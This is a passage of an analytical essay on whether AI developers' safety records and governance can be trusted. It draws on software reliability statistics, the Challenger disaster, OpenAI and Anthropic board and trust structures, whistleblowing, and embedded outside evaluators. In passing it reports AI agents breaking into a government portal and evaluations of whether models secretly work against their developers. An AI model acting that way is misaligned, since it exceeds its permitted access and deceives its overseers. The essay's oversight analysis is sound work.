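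The bound depends on what is counted, and a developer that has handled billions of conversations might object that 20 is the wrong number. If Anthropic was right that the 133 million exchanges on its contractor platforms contained no clear misuse, the rule of three puts the rate of clear misuse below about 1 in 44 million exchanges. But counting the roughly 50,000 people who had access gives a bound of only 1 in 17,000 people. We can learn little from either figure about what a trained biologist intent on making a weapon would have done, because there may have been no such person among the contractors.

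### Software that has not failed yet

Aviation engineers ran into this problem when computers took over control of airliners. Critical systems were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that software met that requirement.

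They imagined an observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run for *t₀* hours without failing. Under their model, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours is

*t₀ / (t₀ + t)*

If *t* equals *t₀*, the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give only even odds of another thousand. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to see a billion, which would take a single copy about 114,000 years. An observer who already had strong reasons to trust the program could be satisfied sooner, but those reasons would have to come from outside the test.

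Littlewood and Strigini also considered the maker's past successes. If a method has worked in all *n* previous projects, and the observer again began with no opinion, the probability that it works next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Twenty successes out of twenty give 21/22, which leaves about a 5% chance of failure. They thought even this was probably optimistic, because it assumes the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody could convincingly measure how similar two pieces of software are. Combining a good company record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but they found the improvement isn't dramatic.

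Fixing every reported fault doesn't solve the problem either. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so those that remain cause failures less often and are harder to find. In data from some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

Littlewood and Strigini did accept that a very large amount of use can eventually demonstrate high reliability. Statistics from many American telephone switches reportedly showed less than three minutes of downtime a year, though that was before a large outage in January 1990. Their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, added that they had never claimed a fixed numerical limit. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the result then depended more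 on whether the test itself was sound. AI developers can also run enormous numbers of automated tests, but by August 2026 Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered gains in its newest model's capabilities.

### Why the next model is a different trial

These formulas treat past and future trials as alike, but AI developers try to make each model more capable than the last. Releasing a model that could not have helped anyone build a weapon doesn't test the filters meant to prevent that. If 15 of a developer's 20 models lacked the dangerous capability, only five releases count as tests, and the upper bound rises from 14% to 45%. Littlewood and Strigini list making small changes from one trusted design to the next among the practices that justify confidence in a new product, but frontier developers compete by making large changes.

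The developer may also face more pressure from rivals and shareholders than before. The same mistake does more harm as models become more capable, so an error rate that was tolerable in 2023 may not be now.

Outsiders also cannot be sure that nothing went wrong with a past release. OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice that its agent had got into an Australian government portal, and stolen model weights or a slow weapons project might stay hidden for much longer. The latest releases are the most relevant to the next one, but any problems with them have had the least time to surface.

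Outsiders also see an unrepresentative set of cases, because companies publicise their successes and journalists write mostly about failures. The developers people study are the ones still at the frontier. If some of them got there by taking risks that happened to turn out well, their good records partly reflect luck.

### How warnings became reassurance at NASA

In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped from a booster rocket through a joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. NASA had launched 24 earlier shuttle missions without losing a vehicle, but it had known about damage to the O-rings for years. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, hot gas had eroded an O-ring on the second shuttle flight,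 in November 1981.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes how engineers came to regard this damage as normal. Often a flight with little or no erosion followed one with erosion, which convinced them that they had fixed the problem. When something happened outside the range they had learned to expect, the circumstances seemed so unusual that they thought it unlikely to recur. Eventually erosion became so common that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Each safe return strengthened their belief that erosion was not a threat.

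Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". NASA waived its requirements for the O-rings and kept flying. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, she says NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the presidential commission, the physicist Richard Feynman described how officials cited damage to a part as evidence that it was safe. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had not failed until it was cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". But NASA had not designed the rings to erode at all. Feynman wrote that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the design has failed and there was no safety factor.

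Feynman found a similar change in the rules for turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. NASA had at first followed the Federal Aviation Administration's convention and counted a cracked blade as a failure. It later counted only blades that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman allowed that the new rule may have been defensible, but it made the record look better without making the engines safer. AI developers can get the same effect by redefining a capability threshold, and each time they do, the claim that no model has crossed it means less.

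Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to taking comfort from the first shot in Russian roulette. Vaughan disagreed. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her argument that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because engineering analysis and later successes had persuaded people that it was safe to fly. Her account is more worrying for anyone who relies on a developer's good faith, because the people at NASA could be sincere, follow their procedures and still drift into a disaster.

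NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The 24 safe flights before the loss of Challenger were little help in deciding which estimate was right. All 24 would succeed 79% of the time under the engineers' estimate and almost always under the managers', a likelihood ratio of only 1.27 in the managers' favour. Someone who started at even odds should have been 56% confident in the managers' estimate after those flights. The loss of Challenger was a thousand times more probable under the engineers' estimate, and should have moved that person's odds to nearly 800 to 1 in the engineers' favour.

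Even the engineers were too optimistic. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, reproduce later NASA estimates that put the early risk at around 1 in 12 or 1 in 10. By the exact formula, 24 successful flights are consistent with a failure rate of up to 12%, so the record had never ruled out a risk that high. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights and dropped significantly only after accidents had exposed its main causes.

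### What carries more information

A defender of developers' records could accept all this and reply that the absence of disasters was the wrong evidence to look at. That is largely right, because near misses happen more often than disasters, so outsiders can learn from them sooner.

Feynman's treatment of the main engines is a good example. They had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times. Thirteen of those failures came in the first half of that time and only three in the second, so engineers were clearly fixing things. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Since a mission ran each engine for about 500 seconds, the risk was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding the problems NASA knew about but had not solved. He would have learned much less about how the engines failed, or whether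 repairs were working, from a spotless record of the same length.

People tend to misread near misses. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers count an event as a success when luck prevented a failure, and then feel safer. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines why some near misses lead to complacency and others to action. Anthropic responded well to the gap on its contractor platforms by raising its risk rating even though it found no clear misuse, whereas NASA did roughly the opposite with the O-rings.

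A low count of incidents may only mean that the developer hasn't looked hard, and a second search can help outsiders judge whether it has. Suppose a developer finds 20 incidents in a set of logs, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the developer's list finds 10 in the same logs, including five that the developer found. The developer caught half of what the reviewer found. If it caught about half of everything, there were around 40 incidents in total. The true number is probably higher, because both searches tend to miss the incidents that are hardest to spot. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem with programs written by separate teams, which often fail on the same difficult inputs.

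Past forecasts show how far to adjust the present one. An American study predicted one reactor core melt in 20,000 years of operation. Benjamin and colleagues count three in about 15,000 years worldwide, roughly four times the predicted rate. They also estimate that the shuttle's real risk before its 25th flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would then have predicted. The forecasters were experts, and they erred mostly because they had not thought of some dangers or had underrated them.

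Nobody can calculate a similar correction for a developer that describes its risks only as "low" or "very low". It should put numbers on its forecasts and include some that can be checked soon, such as how many serious jailbreaks outsiders will find within three months of a release. Good forecasts about jailbreaks wouldn't prove that it was right about catastrophes, but bad ones would be a strong reason for doubt.

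### What a useful record would contain

| Contents | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|
| Each promise, with its exact wording, its date and what keeping it cost | How often the developer keeps promises it would gain by breaking |
| Incidents and near misses, including harmless ones, with who found each and how long that took | How often safeguards fail and how quickly the developer notices |
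| The share of activity that the developer monitored or searched | Whether a low count reflects few failures or little looking |
| Forecasts with numbers and deadlines, published before the outcome | How far the developer tends to underestimate risk |
| Changes to thresholds and definitions, with results under the old version as well | Whether the systems improved or only the definition changed |
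| Releases it delayed or cancelled, and internal warnings it overruled | What it does when safety and profit conflict |

The record should also separate models by what they could do, so that years of experience with weak models don't inflate the apparent evidence about strong ones. It should cover a fixed period rather than examples the developer has picked.

At first, a developer that published all this would look worse than one that published nothing, because its list of failures would be public. Outsiders should treat a missing entry as unknown, not as clean. If careless developers are as likely to stay silent as careful ones, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's opinion of a developer. It should lower that opinion if careful developers are more likely to publish.

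## Whether boards, trusts and staff can hold a developer to its word

Even a complete track record only shows what certain people did under the owners and financial pressures they had at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic both expected those conditions to change, and each gave power over its board to people with no stake in its profits. OpenAI's directors used this power to remove the chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within a week.

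### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company to raise money from investors, capped their returns and left the nonprofit's board in charge. The directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and OpenAI told investors it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no examples. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote on the board, but it offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal and now regretted it. Staff were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion,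 and the sale would probably have collapsed along with the company. Within five days Altman had agreed to return, and three of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the directors had acted within their authority, that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him, and that concerns about product safety had not caused the decision. But Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In one example reported by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three new GPT-4 features, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, it showed approval for only one.

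These accounts can both be true. The directors weren't trying to stop a particular release, but they couldn't supervise safety if they doubted what the chief executive told them. Their silence was a serious mistake, since employees had no reason to side with a board that wouldn't explain itself. But even a good explanation might not have been enough, because almost everyone who could build the models was free to leave and had a financial stake in Altman's return.

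### The powers OpenAI kept in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after objections from critics and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It completed the restructuring on 28 October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors.

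OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a legal form whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. It accepted a stricter rule for safety and security matters, on which its directors may consider only the mission. The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that can order the company to halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's thresholds.

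On paper, this is the strongest internal safety power at either company. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect, so they were largely supervising themselves. OpenAI promised the attorneys general that within a year at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, would have no seat on the company's board.

Outsiders don't know whether the committee has ever ordered a halt. It exists to make decisions like the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but it isn't publicly clear who made that one.

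### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and since then the trustees have elected their successors for one-year terms. The trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust owns a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors.

Anthropic's leaders therefore have no formal control over who joins the trust or which directors it picks. This counts against the claim that Dario Amodei simply appoints his own supervisors, but it doesn't show how much supervising they do. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company by advising it and choosing directors. NDTV Profit's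 *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees could not dismiss the chief executive themselves and would have to find directors willing to do it.

The trust has been slow to use even its power to appoint. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists who held the seven board seats in early October. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, held two, and an investors' representative held one. The trust had filled three of its four seats, appointing the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell and the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan.

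The fourth seat had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps resigned, presumably over a conflict of interest. Narasimhan had joined only in April, so the trust's directors had outnumbered the others for about a month. After Kreps resigned, they made up half of a six-member board, and Anthropic's certificate of incorporation lets the chief executive break a tie. For at least four months, Amodei could therefore have won any vote on which the trust's directors opposed everyone else, because the trustees had not filled the seat.

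Only one of the five original trustees remains, the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano left in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other trustees as of late October: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was vacant.

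The four trustees are distinguished and apparently independent, but none is known mainly for work on making AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. Such a body might still be useful, because a former central banker may be better than an engineer at recognising when a company is fooling itself about risk, provided he sees the evidence. But Shah and Fontaine each run another organisation, and all four trustees must rely heavily on what Anthropic tells them.

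The trustees get advance notice of some actions, such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. Anthropic's safety policy also gives them roles in approving some Risk Reports and requesting outside reviews. They are not known to have publicly overruled management.

### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic introduced the trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the figure. In 2024 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the trust might be powerless, since outsiders couldn't tell how easily investors could remove it. Loops found no such override in the certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October.

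Anthropic's stock-market listing made the override less of a threat from outside investors and more of one from inside the company. Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus. Before the full filing became public, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders would get extra voting power for the first time. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on 26 October, gave the details:

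| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and founders | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the directors the trust does not choose |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters |
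| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

The founders own about 240 million Class A shares each. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company, judging by the share count Lichtenberg gives for Anthropic's charitable fund. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Class F shares will let them keep their votes when they do.

Amodei can't use the Class F share unless a majority of the seven agree. If there is no majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share lasts until the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that the company takes the share back 450 days after that. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups elected in different years, which would slow a hostile takeover.

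There is a reasonable case for the arrangement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported from an early copy of the filing that Anthropic called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders could outvote a fund manager who wanted Anthropic to cut safety spending. They left OpenAI together in 2020, and none has left the group since.

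But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trustees are protected from outside investors but not from the people they are supposed to supervise. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to quit en masse to get their chief executive back, whereas Anthropic's staff could then help reinstate theirs through a lawful vote.

The trust's control of most board seats also weakens one ordinary safeguard. It makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. The Standard reported that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The board has a separate safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell.

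Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. This status protects directors who turn down profit for the public's sake, but it doesn't require them to do so. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Twitter's directors had little choice but to accept the high price, even if they thought Musk would run the site badly, whereas a public benefit corporation's directors could have weighed that concern. Other experts told ABC News that Anthropic had wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty, so a member of the public harmed by a model could not.

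In 2025, OpenAI replaced capped returns with ordinary shares, which it could more easily sell to the public. Listing the shares on a stock exchange would not in itself end the OpenAI Foundation's right to choose directors. OpenAI also agreed to give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

### What staff were allowed to say

Employees might notice a broken promise long before a trustee would. But until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising it or revealing the agreement. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit because he had lost confidence in the company, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

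Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, but Piper then found his signature on company documents that allowed it. Within days OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements and said it would not take back anyone's vested equity.

Anthropic had put similar terms in some severance agreements, and did not address them publicly until July 2024, after Oliver Habryka had written about them. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company would not enforce the clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose them. Neither company volunteered that it used such terms, so it is hard to take former employees' earlier silence as evidence that they had no complaints.

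The "Right to Warn" letter followed in June 2024. Its 13 signatories, 11 of them current or former OpenAI staff, asked developers to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture that lets staff discuss risks publicly while protecting trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

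The last is the most contentious because it would let employees decide when a company's own process has failed. The signatories replied that no adequate process existed yet. OpenAI later published a policy on raising concerns and set up an anonymous hotline.

An internal channel for raising concerns helps only if people trust it. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says a major reason was a memo he had sent the board about weak security. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his dismissal.

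California now gives some of this legal force. SB 53 protects employees who work on assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on their reports. The act makes it unlawful for large developers to break their own safety frameworks, so staff who report a broken framework are reporting illegal conduct, and ordinary whistleblower law generally protects such reports. In 2024, the signatories complained that the law did not cover this kind of risk.

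The act doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist, and its special protections leave out employees whose work doesn't involve safety. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 to cover AI workers more broadly. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### Resigning and holding shares

Many safety staff have left instead of reporting anything. Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. Miles Brundage, who had advised the company on its readiness for advanced AI, left that October and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he didn't accuse the company of breaking a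 particular rule.

Outsiders learn from resignations like these that someone well informed is worried, but they seldom get anything they can check. The company also loses the people most likely to object next time. People leave for many reasons, so a count of departures is weak evidence.

Owning shares also discourages objections. *Form 4* (Rao, 2026), a notice that executives must file when they trade their company's stock, shows that Anthropic's finance chief sold 830,000 shares for about $75 million on 27 November. Such sales are ordinary after a listing. He still held shares and options covering more than 13 million shares, so he gains about $13 million for each dollar the share price rises. Most employees have far less at stake, but they could still lose as much as a house costs if there were a long pause.

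A listing can also make staff more independent. Someone who has sold enough shares to live on can resign or speak up more easily than Kokotajlo could in 2024. Anthropic's listing is too recent to show which effect is stronger.

### Samin's case against Anthropic

Late in 2025 Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, argued that Anthropic would remain untrustworthy unless its governance changed. He wrote mainly for its employees, many of whom had joined because they thought it was different from other developers. He cited the belief that Anthropic would not push the frontier, which he said two early investors had also held, as well as the company's severance agreements, weakened safety policies and lobbying against parts of proposed laws. He concluded that staff should not expect the company's formal commitments to hold when its leaders saw a strong reason to drop them.

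Samin's most useful point is about how Anthropic would learn it was wrong. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that AI might prove extremely hard to make safe, and that the company should assume this until it had enough evidence otherwise. If the evidence was bad, it would "sound the alarm". Samin could find no description of what evidence would count or who would decide. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" for the idea that people would be unable to control the technology. He may be right, but nobody outside his company could tell what would change his mind.

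Samin also doubts that the trust could resist investors. Amodei wrote in a memo about seeking money from the Gulf states that the prospect of future investment could give such backers "soft power". Samin reports that people familiar with the leaders' thinking told him the letter of the safety policy had little to do with what the leaders decided.

Anthropic employees have denied that the company ever explicitly committed to staying behind the frontier, and that it changed its safety policy in bad faith. Neither denial addresses who could overrule the company's leaders if they stopped caring about safety.

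Some of Samin's evidence is thin. He relies on anonymous sources for his claim about the leaders' thinking, and he objects that Hastings has shown no notable concern about catastrophic risk, which is weak evidence of how Hastings votes. "Untrustworthy" is also too broad for a company that disclosed its own filter failure and refused the Department of War. But Samin was right that these good decisions depended on the people in charge. Since he wrote, Anthropic has given the trust a larger role in reviewing Risk Reports and has given its founders a majority of general votes, which they did not have before. The second change matters more, and it makes Anthropic more dependent on the people in charge.

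He suggested that employees write down in advance what would make them quit. This takes little effort, and they would then find it harder to accept a series of small retreats that each seemed reasonable at the time.

### Who can stop a release

| Body | Formal power over a release | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can order a halt | No publicly confirmed halt |
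| OpenAI Foundation's board | Can replace the company's directors | Its predecessor dismissed Altman, who returned within days |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises management | Agreed that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the disputed safeguards |
| Anthropic's board | Can overrule or replace executives | Approved version 3.0 of the safety policy |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None directly, but can replace a majority of directors | Has appointed directors, with no publicly known removal |
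| Staff | None, but can refuse to work, report or resign | Restored Altman; helped force OpenAI to drop its exit terms |

A committee could have delayed a model privately, and outsiders would have seen only a late release. Managers may also have dropped risky plans because they expected the board to object. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish how often these bodies reviewed a release, asked for changes or refused, without revealing details of the models. Until they do, outsiders have little reason to give either company much credit for having such bodies.

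Staff have had the clearest effect so far. In 2023 they changed OpenAI's leadership, though they did so by defeating the board that was meant to restrain the company. In 2024 they changed the company's exit agreements.

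## Whether outsiders can verify and enforce safety claims

Directors, trustees and employees see much more of a developer's work than the public does, but most of them depend on the company for their information, their income or both. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outsiders who would depend on them less. How much those outsiders can verify depends on the terms they accepted, and a developer may still ignore their findings unless someone can force it to act.

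### From a claim to a consequence

Before an auditor can check a developer's claim that its filters against biological weapons work, the claim must be falsifiable, so it has to name the models, platforms and dates it covers. In a 2026 guide to third-party evaluations, OpenAI similarly recommends that reports specify the claim behind each test.

The auditor also needs a standard. Somebody has to decide how much downtime is acceptable, and whether filters that catch 90% of dangerous requests count as working. If the developer sets the standard alone, it can choose one it already meets.

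To verify a safety claim, an auditor needs access to settings and records, and to staff who might mention a platform missing from the official list. One kind of record may not be enough. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging. An auditor who finds a gap must be free to publish it, or at least to tell readers that the developer required an omission.

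Finally, someone must be able to make the developer fix the gap, delay a release or pay a penalty. Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) quotes Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. She wants developers to be required to fix what testers find, and testers to have a way to tell the people affected about a failed check.

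### How much an auditor can rule out

Miles Brundage, first author of the 2020 paper on verifiable claims, now works on these problems at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) again call for outside experts to check confidential material on the public's behalf. The auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before its release and a bad decision process can undo good safeguards.

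Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly describe one system. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is yet technically or organisationally feasible.

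Even a good audit today can show that the evidence the auditors saw supports a claim, but not that they saw all the evidence. The public therefore has to rely partly on the developer's honesty.

With more access to internal material, METR has been able to rely less on Anthropic's assurances when reviewing its safety claims. In a pilot review, METR (2025) asked Anthropic to fill in a checklist confirming the assumptions on which its safety argument depended, but could not publish the answers. For its review of the February 2026 Risk Report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review. It also got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). This was a real improvement, but METR still depended on Anthropic for the answers.

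Audits also go out of date. Changing one setting can make a correct report wrong the next day, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They would combine periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as software settings.

### The September pledges

On 12 September, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Dario Amodei promised to give an outside team desks and badges at Anthropic and access to its training and safety procedures. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that the evaluators could publish their main findings without Anthropic's editorial control, including what access they "received or didn't receive". Disclosing this access is valuable because it shows readers what the evaluators could not examine. Sam Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI.

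Ough thought the pledge might last partly because it could discourage legislation. That is a plausible reason for developers to start such a programme, but they would have less reason to continue it if the threat of legislation faded.

Anthropic named its first partner six days later. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described embedded evaluators as people who could watch a model develop during training, speak directly to employees and check that the company was keeping its safety commitments.

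That same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with any frontier developer. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Accenture also helps Anthropic promote its tools to companies, so Accenture seems to fail this test. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations, though Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

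### What evaluators had received by December

Agreeing on the terms was harder than making the pledges. Reuters reported in October that both developers had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which draws on the Reuters reporting, says Anthropic then became more flexible.

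Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover.

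OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. The arrangements at the two companies differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Some material off limits; narrow redactions | At work since October |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish | Review began by October |
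| Faculty at Anthropic | Models and their safeguards | Less access than METR, and weaker publication rights | Early stage |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Restrictions on using what staff say | Four-month pilot announced |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed | Announced; a second assessment depends on further talks |
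| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on internal-only models | Six-week pilot due to start |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | Announced |

Anthropic has therefore largely carried out its pledge with one evaluator. OpenAI has arranged useful research but hasn't given anyone the access Altman promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack, where employees discuss their work.

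The scope of the work is a bigger weakness than the access. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four organisations is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. They might learn a lot about how its models behave and still be unable to settle a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The rules on talking to staff also favour OpenAI. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a serious problem may not want the company to know about the conversation. Apollo also can't publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. It is reasonable to want confirmation, since one employee's account may be wrong.

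OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, reportedly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. The three objected strongly to the terms, which they considered a retreat from Altman's promise. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, employees will remember them when deciding what to tell an assessor.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It lets them ask to speak to more employees, and some of the other terms are better than the critics' summary suggests. Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work essential. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will list every access request that OpenAI refused,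 and will give its unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce also plans a longer assessment in early 2027 that covers how test results affect decisions to release a model.

It is too early to judge OpenAI's programme by its results, because the pilots have barely begun. METR has worked inside Anthropic for longer. Its November finding that AI was nearly doubling the pace of Anthropic's model improvement suggests that an evaluator can publish uncomfortable conclusions about a company that gives it access.

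### How independent METR is

METR now examines both of the leading developers, so its independence matters a lot. Critics complain about some of its ties. METR began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. METR is also reviewing a kind of policy that it helped Holden Karnofsky invent. The Straits Times reports that David Sacks and other critics also object to its ties to Anthropic's investors.

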